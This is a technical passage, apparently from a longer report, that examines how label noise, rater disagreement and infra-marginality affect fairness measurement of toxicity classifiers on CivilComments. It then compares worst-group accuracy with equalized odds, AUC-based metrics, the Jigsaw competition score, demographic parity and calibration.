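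## Label noise and unequal difficulty between slices

A classifier may have low accuracy on a slice because it treats comments about one group unfairly, or only because those comments are harder to judge. Comments about some groups are more ambiguous than comments about others. The reference label is the majority vote of a few raters, and different raters could have voted the other way on an ambiguous comment. Even an ideal classifier would therefore disagree with the labels more often on slices with more ambiguous comments, and its worst slice would be one of these.

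Suppose that raters mislabeled 15% of the comments in a slice, at random. A perfect classifier would disagree with every wrong label and score 85%. If a classifier's real accuracy is a, and a share e of the labels is wrong at random, then:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a classifier is really 90% accurate on two slices, but 15% of the labels are wrong in one slice and 5% in the other, it would score 78% on the first and 86% on the second. The wrong labels alone would create this eight-point gap.

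Label errors can also be systematic. If raters regularly mistake reclaimed slurs for abuse, a classifier trained on their labels will learn the same mistake, which will count as correct on test data labeled the same way. Label errors can therefore hide unfair treatment as well as make a fair classifier look unfair.

### Infra-marginality

Error rates can differ between groups even when a classifier applies the same standard to everyone. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. For example, a classifier that computed the exact probability that each comment is toxic, given its text, and flagged every comment above 50% could still have different error rates for different groups.

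| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with a low probability | 900 at 5% | 600 at 5% |
| Comments with a high probability | 100 at 90% | 400 at 70% |
| Toxic comments flagged | 90 of 135 (66.7%) | 280 of 310 (90.3%) |
| Harmless comments passed | 855 of 865 (98.8%) | 570 of 690 (82.6%) |

The classifier misses a third of the toxic comments about group A and flags 17% of the harmless ones about group B. To catch more of the toxic comments about group A, it would have to flag comments with only a 5% chance of being toxic. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, the usual legal and economic ideas of fairness concern the margin, meaning whether the same threshold applies to everyone. Error rates also depend on how many comments lie far from the threshold, which the classifier doesn't control.

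ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones in Broward County, Florida. In the same data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offenses. With rearrest rates that far apart, a single threshold would produce unequal error rates even if every risk estimate were accurate.

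Infra-marginality could also explain why DistilBERT flags a comment more readily when a larger share of the comments mentioning the same group are toxic. DistilBERT may be overreacting to the mention, but a classifier that estimated every probability correctly would show the same pattern.

Infra-marginality justifies a gap only if the classifier makes good use of the whole comment. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank can discriminate by estimating risk from an applicant's neighborhood alone. Its estimates may be right on average, but it will refuse creditworthy people who live in risky areas. A classifier that scores comments mainly by the word "gay" makes the same kind of error. Hartmann's team raised the toxicity scores that commercial services gave a sentence just by changing its identity term, so infra-marginality does not fully explain those services' gaps.

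"WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts" says that differences in difficulty between groups could explain at least part of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments-WILDS. The paper's preferred test would have been to train a classifier only on comments about one group and measure its accuracy. But comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data. A classifier trained on so few would do badly even if the comments were easy, so the test could not separate difficulty from a failure of the model.

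Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into noise, which even the best possible classifier could not avoid with the same information; bias, which arises when a type of model cannot fit the group well; and variance, which comes from the particular training sample. They prove that if noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected error on both only if it gets more information or does worse than it could on one of them. They also warn that noise is hard to estimate for complex inputs, which include text.

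### How raters disagree

Raters often disagree about toxicity. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), they disagreed in some way on 85% of comments. But the objection holds only if disagreement also varies with the group a comment mentions.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that agreement between raters varies with the group a post is about. The researchers collected new ratings for 2,520 posts from ToxiGen, a mostly machine-written dataset, and for versions of these posts with invented replies around them. Each post received six ratings, three from members of the group it targeted and three from other people. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ people to 0.47 for posts about women.

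The table sets these values beside the accuracies of DistilBERT with group DRO, for the four groups that appear in both datasets.

| Group | Rater agreement (alpha) | Accuracy on harmless comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.47 | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslims | 0.34 | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Black people | 0.32 | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| LGBTQ people | 0.30 | 76.0% | 73.7% |

Accuracy on harmless comments is lower where raters agree less, which fits the objection. But accuracy on toxic comments doesn't follow rater agreement. It is highest for comments about Black people, the group with the lowest accuracy on harmless comments, whereas ambiguity alone would tend to lower both. With only four groups and two quite different datasets, the evidence isn't conclusive, but the table suggests that the classifier's tendency to flag comments about Black people also contributes to its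 low accuracy on the harmless ones.

Members of the targeted group and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jews, but for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members recognized.

#### The same comments, three pools of raters

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested how rater identity affects toxicity ratings of comments from Civil Comments. They selected 8,500 comments that mention African Americans, 8,500 that mention LGBTQ people and 8,500 that mention neither, for a total of 25,500. The raters were American and formed three pools: one African American, one LGBTQ and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave every comment five ratings, on a scale from −2 (very toxic) to 1 (not toxic).

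Overall, the rater pools differed little. The control pool's odds of rating comments as toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and its difference from the African American pool was not statistically significant. On individual comments, the pools often differed more. The control pool's average rating differed by at least one point from the African American pool's on 12.4% of comments and from the LGBTQ pool's on 12.5%. These differences went in both directions, so they largely canceled out.

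Four of the five control raters found the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ raters did. Another commenter remarked sarcastically that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called this toxic, but no control rater did.

Part of the 12% must be chance, because five people are a small sample. The study had no second control pool to show how often two similar pools differ by a full point. Goyal and colleagues also report that 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned an identity, compared with about 50% of those on which the pools' averages were equal. But they had chosen two thirds of the sample for its identity mentions, so these figures imply large differences on about 13% of comments with a mention and 11% of the others, a modest gap.

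Such differences can still change what a classifier does. The team trained a separate classifier on each pool's ratings. A comment objecting to the idea that gay marriage is a sin scored 0.52 with the control pool's classifier and 0.12 with the LGBTQ pool's. At a threshold of 0.5, only the control pool's classifier would flag it.

#### Error or difference of opinion

Newer work supports a link between raters' identity and their ratings, but it also shows that members of a group don't all share one opinion. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarized ratings to raters' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examines. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, finds that the effect of identity depends on the task and that a rater's group does not reliably predict their ratings. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) adds that members of the same group differ over reclaimed language, so a majority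 vote among insiders also discards some of their views.

Better instructions can remove mistakes but not differences of opinion. Student raters for *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reached an alpha of 0.56 after three rounds of training, within the 0.46 to 0.64 range that the paper lists for earlier datasets. *ToxiREX* (2026) shows how to tell mistakes from differences of opinion. Its annotators reviewed their disagreements and marked each as an error, a pair of compatible answers, a result of an earlier disagreement, or not reducible to any of these.

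### Comments in the wrong slice

Slicing by label makes label errors more damaging. When raters mislabel a harmless comment as toxic, the comment goes into the toxic slice, and a classifier that correctly treats it as harmless loses accuracy there. This can happen even when raters are careful. If 30% of all possible raters would find a comment toxic, a panel of ten will give it six or more toxic votes about 5% of the time.

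Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones for every identity in the benchmark, so if raters mislabel even a small share of them as toxic, those comments can make up a good part of a toxic slice. The table shows the effect for the real slice sizes, assuming that raters mislabeled 2% of the harmless comments about each group and made no other errors.

| Identity | Harmless comments in the toxic slice | Perfect classifier's accuracy on the toxic slice | DistilBERT's accuracy on it |
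|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 247 of 1,260 | 80.4% | 69.2% |
| Female | 289 of 2,270 | 87.3% | 73.7% |
| Other religions | 61 of 520 | 88.3% | 72.0% |
| Male | 247 of 2,203 | 88.8% | 75.1% |
| Muslim | 109 of 1,627 | 93.3% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ | 66 of 1,216 | 94.6% | 73.7% |
| White | 117 of 2,246 | 94.8% | 78.8% |
| Black | 68 of 1,537 | 95.6% | 79.6% |

The same rate of mislabeling harmless comments as toxic lowers a perfect classifier's measured accuracy by about 20 points on toxic comments that mention Christians and 4 points on those that mention Black people. Mislabeling toxic comments as harmless has a much smaller effect. If raters had done this to one in ten toxic comments that mention Christians, the mislabeled comments would make up only about 1% of the harmless slice.

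DistilBERT's accuracies follow a similar order, with Christians lowest and white and Black people highest. Label noise could therefore explain part of the ranking, but so could infra-marginality or a classifier that overreacts to identity mentions. All three would produce low accuracy on toxic comments about groups that rarely appear in toxic comments, so the ranking is not enough to determine which of them is responsible.

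In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), Adebayo, Hall and colleagues tested the effect of wrong test labels. They kept each model fixed, flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random, and compared the results for the largest and smallest groups. In every dataset, including Civil Comments divided by sex, calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group. They conclude that label errors make fairness audits unreliable.

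Wrong labels can also distort training when a method gives extra weight to high-loss comments, because mislabeled comments tend to have a high loss too. When Jo and colleagues added random label errors to Civil Comments, their method POTER and two others still performed fairly well.

### The best attainable accuracy

One reply to the objection is to compare each slice with the highest accuracy any classifier could reach on it (its noise ceiling). This ceiling must be at least as high as the best existing classifier's accuracy. ProME's worst-group accuracy is 78.7%, so the ceiling is at least about that high on all 16 slices. Noise therefore can't fully explain DistilBERT's 69.2% on toxic comments that mention Christians, since at least 9.5 points of the shortfall were avoidable. ProME's result also limits how many labels can be wrong. If raters had mislabeled more than about 2.2% of harmless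 comments about Christians, even a perfect classifier would score below 78.7% on the toxic slice, unless it had learned some of the raters' mistakes.

Vote shares can be used to estimate the accuracy ceiling. If a share p of all raters would call a comment toxic, the best guess about one rater's answer is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Averaging this over many comments gives the lowest possible error rate. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that using few raters makes the estimated error too low, and the ceiling therefore too high. For a comment that 40% of people find toxic, the lowest possible error rate is 40%, but estimates from panels of four raters would average about 30%.

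The formula describes agreement with a single rater, but the benchmark uses a majority vote, which is more stable. A new panel of ten would give the same comment six or more toxic votes only 17% of the time. A ceiling calculated for single raters would therefore make the benchmark look harder than it is.

Slices also need separate treatment of toxic and harmless comments. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extend the method to the average of the false positive and false negative rates. With θ as the overall share of toxic comments:

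lowest average error = average over comments of ½ × min(p / θ, (1 − p) / (1 − θ))

In the infra-marginality example, the best possible average of the two slice accuracies is 82.8% for group A and 86.5% for group B. The lower of two accuracies can't exceed their average, so no classifier could have a worst-group accuracy above 82.8% on these comments. An auditor could calculate the same limit for each identity in Civil Comments, after adjusting for the majority vote, and report how far the classifier falls below it.

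### Relabeling and scoring against individual raters

Researchers could instead collect more ratings for the worst slice. Ten new ratings for each toxic comment that mentions Christians would take 12,600 judgments. Raters have to recheck the classifier's correct decisions as well as its mistakes, because correcting only the labels that disagree with the classifier can raise its score but never lower it. They also need to recheck a sample of the harmless slice to look for toxic comments mislabeled as harmless.

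Goyal and colleagues recommend that members of the groups mentioned do some of this rating. Suvarna and colleagues used such ratings as the correct labels and found that existing moderation tools were 63.6% accurate on average. Two models they trained on these ratings did 5.5% better than GPT-o4-mini, one of the existing tools they tested. Some of the existing tools' errors therefore came from training on the judgments of people outside those groups, and better labels could reduce them.

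A single label still hides the minority's view, however many people vote. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, score classifiers against individual raters instead. They first correct for people who contradict themselves, using 100,696 repeat ratings in the Civil Comments data. If raters change their answer with probability r when they see a comment again, the chance that any one rating differs from the rater's usual opinion is

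(1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Among comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, r was 0.291, which implies about an 18% chance that a rater's label differs from their usual judgment. For a comment with six toxic votes out of ten, correcting for these inconsistencies raises the estimated share of people who usually find it toxic from 60% to about 65%.

Gordon and colleagues scored a hypothetical classifier that matches every majority label and would therefore have a worst-group accuracy of 100%. Against individual judgments, its true positive rate was only 49.4%, so about half of all "toxic" judgments were about comments that the majority considered harmless.

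Worst-group accuracy could use the same idea by counting a comment that 60% of raters found toxic as 0.6 of a comment in the toxic slice and 0.4 in the harmless one. One vote could then no longer move the whole comment from one slice to the other. The highest achievable accuracy would still be lower on ambiguous slices, and a small group's opinion would still carry little weight. *Jury Learning* (2022) addresses the second problem by predicting how individual raters would judge a comment and letting developers choose whose judgments should determine the classification.

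### Whether the cause matters to the people affected

Some researchers treat a gap as a problem whatever its cause. Goyal and colleagues suggest that subtle insults, which are harder to detect, may be more common against some groups, and they write that such unequal failure "does create inequity" even if nobody intends it. Chen and colleagues assume that differences in error are discriminatory, then choose a remedy based on the cause. More training data can reduce variance, a more flexible model can reduce statistical bias, and more information about each case can reduce noise.

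For a comment section, the missing information might be the conversation around a reply, which the Civil Comments raters did not see. But when Suvarna and colleagues added invented replies as context for posts, members of the targeted group and outsiders disagreed less about posts on Asian and Black people and more about posts on the other six groups.

The argument from harm is convincing when comments are hard to judge, because removing a harmless comment harms the person who wrote it even if the wording was difficult to classify. The argument is weaker when the label is wrong. If raters mislabel a harmless comment as toxic and the classifier leaves it up, that decision counts as an error even though it harmed no one.

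## Other fairness metrics for the same classifiers

Worst-group accuracy is one of several ways to compare how a classifier treats comments about different groups. Other metrics measure the gaps between groups, how the classifier ranks comments about each group, how often it flags them, or whether a score means the same thing for every group. The choice of metric can change which of two classifiers looks fairer.

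### Equal rates or a high minimum

Equalized odds requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same true negative rate. Researchers measure departures from it as a gap, for example the highest true positive rate minus the lowest. For DistilBERT with group DRO, the gap is 10.4 points in true positive rates and 20.4 points in true negative rates. The larger gap is between non-toxic slices, although the lowest accuracy is on a toxic slice.

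The table compares three invented classifiers.

| Classifier | True positive rates | True negative rates | Largest gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally poor | 60% for every group | 60% for every group | 0 points | 60% |
| Uneven | 70% to 95% | 80% to 95% | 25 points | 70% |
| Never flags | 0% for every group | 100% for every group | 0 points | 0% |

The uneven classifier is more accurate than the equally poor one on every slice but has the largest gap. The classifier that never flags anything satisfies equalized odds perfectly.

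High worst-group accuracy limits the accuracy gap between slices. If every slice has an accuracy of at least 90%, for example, no two can differ by more than 10 points. But the gap can also be small when accuracy is low on every slice.

Reichert and colleagues applied equalized odds more coarsely, comparing error rates between comments that mention any identity and comments that mention none. This can reveal whether a classifier over-flags identity mentions in general, but not which groups are affected. They also ran their classifier and Perspective on tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned identities. They assumed that politicians would not post toxic tweets, so they counted every flag as a false positive. This test needs no toxicity labels, but it cannot measure missed abuse, and it overcounts false positives if any of the flagged tweets were toxic.

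#### Making better-served groups worse off

A developer can close a gap between groups by improving results for the worse-served group or by worsening them for the better-served one. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call the second approach "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, and argue that many fairness methods do it because they measure only differences between groups. For example, a cancer detector could equalize detection rates by missing more cancers in one group without finding any more in the other.

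The same thing could happen in moderation. Suppose a classifier passes 95% of harmless comments about Christians and 75% of those about Muslims. If the developer flagged a random 21% of the comments about Christians that the classifier passes, both rates would be about 75%. The gap in true negative rates would disappear, but the site would treat every comment about Muslims as before.

The developer could not raise worst-group accuracy by making this change, because lowering accuracy on other slices cannot raise the minimum. The score would stay the same as long as those slices stayed above the current minimum, and would fall if any of them dropped below it.

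*Minimax Group Fairness (2020)* mathematically compares equalizing error across groups with minimizing the highest group error. A classifier that does the latter is called minimax. Suppose the minimax errors for three groups are 20%, 12% and 5%. Any classifier of the same type with equal errors must have an error of at least 20% for every group, because 20% is the lowest achievable highest error. Equality would therefore leave the first group no better off and make the other two worse off. This argument compares the best achievable classifiers, so it does not show that a classifier with higher worst-group accuracy than another is always better for every group.

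Improving results for one slice sometimes requires worse results for another, as when a site lowers its threshold to catch more abuse. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that bring no such benefit, so their argument does not rule out this tradeoff.

#### How high the floor should be

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints as an alternative to equal rates. These constraints require a system to reach an acceptable level for every group. For example, a site could require at least 80% accuracy on every slice. Worst-group accuracy is the highest such minimum that a classifier meets, but the site must still decide what level is acceptable and whether it should be the same for toxic and harmless slices.

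A fixed floor and a maximized minimum correspond to different theories of justice. Maximin theory always gives priority to improving the position of the worst off. Under a sufficientarian theory, that priority ends once every group reaches the floor, because what matters is that everyone has enough. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It? (2024)* warns that fairness criteria based on either theory can reintroduce levelling down if they require equality between groups. For example, a system can meet a requirement that the same share of each group have "enough" by pushing members of the better-off group below the threshold. The paper avoids this by requiring only that M(a) > t for every group a, where M is the chosen measure and t is the minimum.

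It also criticizes an earlier discussion of maximin for not explaining why the principle should apply to groups. The question matters for moderation because a slice's accuracy is an average. If the classifier passes 90% of harmless comments about Muslims, the mistakes might be spread over hundreds of writers, or the classifier might silence a few people by consistently misjudging their wording.

The best argument for equality across groups is that being heard in a discussion depends partly on how much others are heard, whereas a cancer diagnosis is just as valuable to a patient whatever other patients receive. The uneven classifier in the table removes 20% of harmless comments about one group and 5% of those about another. If the site's readers are arguing about a conflict between those groups, this difference can distort the discussion even if accuracy for both groups is above an agreed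 floor. That is a good reason to publish the gap alongside worst-group accuracy, but not to prefer the classifier that is 60% accurate for everyone.

### Ranking metrics

Equalized odds and worst-group accuracy both depend on the decision threshold. Borkan and colleagues argued that the choice of threshold can drastically change the results, and that some uses, such as ordering comments, don't need a threshold. They therefore proposed metrics based on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an expected AUC of 0.5.

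Each identity has three AUCs, each computed from a different combination of comments. "Subgroup" means comments that mention the identity, "background" means all comments that do not, and "positive" means toxic.

| Metric | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the identity | Mention the identity | The classifier separates toxic from harmless comments poorly within the group |
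| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | Background | Mention the identity | False positives on comments that mention the identity |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | Mention the identity | Background | Missed abuse in comments that mention the identity |

In simulations, Borkan's team shifted all of one group's scores upwards. Subgroup AUC stayed at 1.0 because the order within the group had not changed. BPSN AUC fell to 0.76 because many harmless comments about the group scored higher than toxic background comments. An equally large downward shift left BPSN AUC at 1.0 and reduced BNSP AUC to 0.77.

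A smaller upward shift barely affected any of the three AUCs, since almost every toxic comment still outscored every harmless one. To detect such shifts, the team added the average equality gap, which compares comments with the same label:

average equality gap = ½ − P(background comment scores higher than comment about the group)

The gap is 0 if neither comments about the group nor other comments tend to score higher, 0.5 if comments about the group always score higher, and −0.5 if they never do. It is calculated separately for toxic and harmless comments, and both values were 0.42 for the small shift. Whether that is a problem depends on how the classifier is used, because a single threshold could still separate toxic from harmless comments in both sets.

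Results for Perspective on template sentences show why one AUC per identity is not enough. In Perspective's first version, subgroup AUC for "homosexual" was 0.98, but BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. After Jigsaw rebalanced the training data, BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". But the average equality gap on harmless sentences with "gay" fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. These sentences still scored higher than about 97% of other harmless sentences, although they outscored toxic sentences without the word less often than before.

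#### Why Jigsaw's researchers abandoned pinned AUC

The same researchers had earlier used a single metric, pinned AUC, which is the AUC computed on a mix of comments about one group and an equal number drawn from the whole dataset. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) shows that pinned AUC depends on how many of the comments about the group are toxic, even if the classifier's score for each comment stays the same.

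Randomly deleting half of the harmless template sentences containing "gay" raised pinned AUC for the first version of Perspective from 0.87 to 0.91, as if the bias had shrunk. This happened because pinned AUC is an average of four AUCs, each weighted by its share of all the toxic–harmless pairs. The AUC that revealed the bias compares harmless comments about the group with toxic comments from the whole dataset, and the deletion reduced its weight from a quarter to about 17%.

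Worst-group accuracy avoids this distortion because it computes accuracy separately for each label. Pinned AUC is still in use. Hartmann and colleagues used it for the per-group results in their audit of commercial services, so those results depend partly on the mix of toxic and harmless texts about each group.

#### Whether one threshold misleads

Borkan et al. object to metrics that depend on a single threshold, while the WILDS paper rejects subgroup AUC for CivilComments because that metric assumes a separate threshold for each identity.

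Two invented classifiers show that each side has identified a real problem. Each gives the same score to every comment of one kind.

| | Wrong threshold | Biased scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments about Muslims | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Toxic comments about Muslims | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Harmless comments about Christians | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Toxic comments about Christians | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Subgroup AUC, both groups | 1.0 | 1.0 |
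| BPSN AUC for Muslims | 1.0 | 0 |
| Worst-group accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Highest worst-group accuracy at any single threshold | 100% | 0% |

Raising the threshold to 0.75 would make the first classifier perfect, but no single threshold can do the same for the second, because it scores harmless comments about Muslims higher than toxic comments about Christians. Neither worst-group accuracy at 0.5 nor subgroup AUC distinguishes between the two cases. BPSN AUC does, because it compares scores across groups. The designers' objection therefore applies to subgroup AUC but not to BPSN or BNSP AUC. Reporting worst-group accuracy at several thresholds would largely answer the objection from Borkan's team.

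Good AUCs also don't guarantee good decisions. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that results can differ between thresholds and leave choosing a good one to future work. In Surana's experiments, reweighting the training data raised BPSN AUC for all eight identities, but at a threshold of 0.5, the difference in error rate between comments about a group and background comments grew for four of the seven identities with published gaps. For Black people, BPSN AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82 while the error gap grew from 16.7 to 22.8 points. The test set had only 146 comments about Black people, so the size of that increase is uncertain, but one metric can clearly improve while the other worsens.

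### The Jigsaw competition score

Jigsaw's 2019 competition combined the three AUCs for each identity with the AUC over all comments. According to slides hosted by Data Council, more than 3,000 teams took part, and the winners used BERT. The score was:

score = 0.25 × overall AUC + 0.25 × (M(subgroup) + M(BPSN) + M(BNSP))

M is a power mean, which combines the values for the competition's nine identities into one number:

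M = ((m₁^p + m₂^p + ... + m₉^p) / 9)^(1/p), with p = −5

*Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization* (Khan, 2023) gives the four equal weights, and *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) gives the exponent and the number of identities. The formula printed in the second paper omits the final power of 1/p, which returns the result to the scale of an AUC. The CivilComments-WILDS designers describe the score as including pinned AUC, but its formula uses the three newer AUCs instead.

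The exponent p determines how much the lowest values count. With p = 1, M is the ordinary average, and as p becomes more negative, M approaches the minimum. The table shows the result for eight identities with an AUC of 0.95 and one with 0.75.

| Exponent p | M |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 0.928 |
| −5 (competition) | 0.908 |
| −20 | 0.834 |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 0.750 |

The power mean is a softened minimum, though with an exponent of −5 it is much closer to the average than to the minimum. Starting from these values, a small improvement for the worst identity raises M about four times as much as the same improvement for one of the others. With a strict minimum, improving the others would have no effect. The power mean therefore gives developers a reason to keep improving every group, and it is less sensitive to noise in one small group.

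However, it also lets a team offset a failure on one group with gains elsewhere. If BPSN AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.75 for one identity and stayed at 0.95 for the rest, the final score would drop by only 0.010. The team could recover that by raising overall AUC by 0.042. Under worst-group accuracy, improvements elsewhere cannot offset a failure in the worst slice.

A model can also have a higher competition score than another and still detect fewer toxic comments. Vaidya and colleagues compared ten models on the competition data. A convolutional neural network beat logistic regression on overall AUC (0.964 to 0.949) and on the power mean of subgroup AUCs (0.921 to 0.900). But at a threshold of 0.5, it detected 47% of toxic comments, compared with 50% for logistic regression. Their best model, which was trained to predict identity mentions along with toxicity, had an overall AUC of 0.971 and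 still missed 41% of toxic comments. Vaidya and colleagues do not report accuracy by slice, but a classifier that misses so many toxic comments overall is unlikely to have high worst-group accuracy. A lower threshold might solve much of this problem.

The power mean of AUCs is still in use. *Bi-Attention HateXplain (2026)*, a paper on explaining hate speech classifiers, reports it separately for subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC, so readers can see what kind of error causes a low result.

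### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires a classifier to flag the same share of comments about every group, whether or not the comments are toxic. For two groups, the gap is:

demographic parity gap = |share of comments about group A flagged − share of comments about group B flagged|

Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, use this gap to choose between classifiers as new cases arrive. Instead of running every classifier on every case, their method tries them one at a time and gradually settles on the one with the highest value of

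accuracy − λ × gap − cost of use

where λ sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. In one experiment, the candidates were 56 older language models, including several from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Each had judged the same 2,000 Civil Comments, of which 1,000 mentioned Black people, 1,000 mentioned white people and 29.4% were toxic. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
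|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 29.5% | 0.2 points |
| RedPajama-INCITE Base 3B | 53.8% | 76.1 points |
| text-ada-001 and three others | 70.6% | 0.0 points |
| Falcon-7B Instruct | 71.2% | 2.0 points |
| RedPajama-INCITE Instruct 3B | 72.2% | 9.1 points |

Four models had no gap and an accuracy of 70.6%, exactly the share of harmless comments. They most likely never flagged anything, which would give them a worst-group accuracy of zero. OPT-66B also had almost no gap, but its accuracy was close to the share of toxic comments, so it probably flagged nearly everything. Only six of the 56 models were more accurate than a program that never flags a comment.

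With these candidates, the selection rule can pick a model that is useless for moderation. Falcon-7B Instruct is 0.6 points more accurate than the four models with no gap, but its own gap is 2.0 points. If λ is above about 0.3 and every model costs the same, the rule selects from the four models that seem to flag nothing. Kher and colleagues note that their method also works with equalized odds, but that would not solve this problem, because a classifier that never flags anything has no equalized odds gap either. Requiring a minimum accuracy on every slice would exclude such a classifier.

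#### Why equal flag rates can require mistakes

In the CivilComments-WILDS test set, 9.4% of comments that mention Christians are labeled toxic, compared with 31.5% of those that mention Black people. A classifier that agreed with every label would flag those same shares. Its worst-group accuracy would be 100%, but its demographic parity gap would be 22 percentage points.

To flag equal shares, the classifier would have to flag harmless comments about Christians, leave up toxic comments about Black people, or both. Suppose it flags a share f of each group's comments, and the groups' toxic shares are a and b, with a smaller than b. For any f between a and b, the highest possible accuracies are:

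accuracy on harmless comments about the first group = (1 − f) / (1 − a)

accuracy on toxic comments about the second group = f / b

Raising f lowers one and raises the other, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. Solving for that point gives:

highest possible worst-group accuracy = 1 / (1 + b − a)

For comments about Christians and Black people, this is 1 / 1.221, or about 82% (ignoring comments that mention both). The classifier would flag 26% of each group's comments. It would wrongly flag about 2,190 harmless comments about Christians and miss about 280 toxic ones about Black people, even though it could have classified all of them correctly.

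The conflict is much smaller for the groups that Kher's team compared. In the same test set, 28.2% of comments about white people and 31.5% of comments about Black people are toxic, so the formula allows a worst-group accuracy of about 97%. A large gap between these two groups is therefore a warning sign, while a large gap between Christians and Black people may only reflect different rates of toxic labels.

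Demographic parity has the practical advantage of needing no toxicity labels. Kher and colleagues can update their estimate of the gap as soon as a classifier makes a decision, whereas updating the accuracy estimate requires the correct label. Rater mistakes also do not affect the estimated gap, so a high flag rate for one group still shows up even when the classifier learned it from wrong labels.

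Counterfactual token fairness also does not require toxicity labels. Khan describes it as the average change in a classifier's score when researchers swap the identity term in a sentence, as Hartmann and colleagues did in their audit. Some swaps change the meaning, however, because a stereotype about one group may make no sense for another. The researchers who proposed the metric therefore measured toxic and harmless comments separately, using texts of at most ten tokens (words or parts of words).

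### Calibration by group

A classifier is calibrated for a group if its scores match how often comments about that group are toxic. Among comments about Muslims that score 0.7, for example, 70% should be toxic. More generally, for every identity i and score s:

P(toxic | mentions i, score = s) = s

To measure departures from this, researchers sort the group's comments into bins by score and compute:

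calibration error = sum over bins of (share of the group's comments in the bin) × |average score − share toxic|

Calibration matters most when a site handles comments differently depending on their scores. For example, a site might automatically remove comments that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.5 and 0.95 to a moderator. Of the comments removed, 4% of those about Christians might be non-toxic, compared with 30% of those about Black people. Worst-group accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 does not reveal this difference, because it treats a score of 0.51 the same as a score of 0.99. Good overall calibration does not rule it out either. Surana found that one classifier was well calibrated on all comments but less so on those that mentioned identities.

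Good calibration alone is little evidence that a classifier can recognize abuse. Suppose a program uses only the identity mention and gives every comment about Christians a score of 0.094 and every comment about Black people a score of 0.315, the groups' toxic shares in the test set. It is perfectly calibrated for both groups. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags nothing, and at 0.3 it flags every comment about Black people and none about Christians, so its worst-group accuracy is zero at both thresholds. Conversely, a classifier that scored every toxic comment 0.51 and every harmless one 0.49 would have a worst-group accuracy of 100% at a threshold of 0.5 but very poor calibration.

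Calibration can also conflict with equalized odds. The classifier in the earlier example of infra-marginality was perfectly calibrated, but its true positive rates for the two groups differed by almost 24 points.

### Comparison of the metrics

All the metrics in the table need identity labels for the test comments, except counterfactual token fairness, which needs identity terms that researchers can swap.

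| Metric | What else it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | Toxicity labels and a threshold | A high error rate in any one slice | Errors in the other slices, and faults that appear only at other thresholds |
| Equalized odds gap | Toxicity labels and a threshold | Unequal error rates between groups | Equally poor results for every group |
| Subgroup AUC | Toxicity labels | Poor ranking within a group | Scores that are too high or too low for the whole group |
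| BPSN AUC | Toxicity labels | Harmless comments about a group that outscore toxic background comments | Missed abuse, and a badly chosen threshold |
| BNSP AUC | Toxicity labels | Toxic comments about a group that score below harmless background comments | False positives, and a badly chosen threshold |
| Average equality gap | Toxicity labels | Score shifts, including small ones | Poor separation of toxic from harmless comments, if scores are equally poor for every group |
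| Competition score | Toxicity labels | Poor ranking overall or for particular identities | A failure on one group that better results elsewhere offset, and a badly chosen threshold |
| Demographic parity gap | A threshold | Unequal flag rates | Whether the flags are correct |
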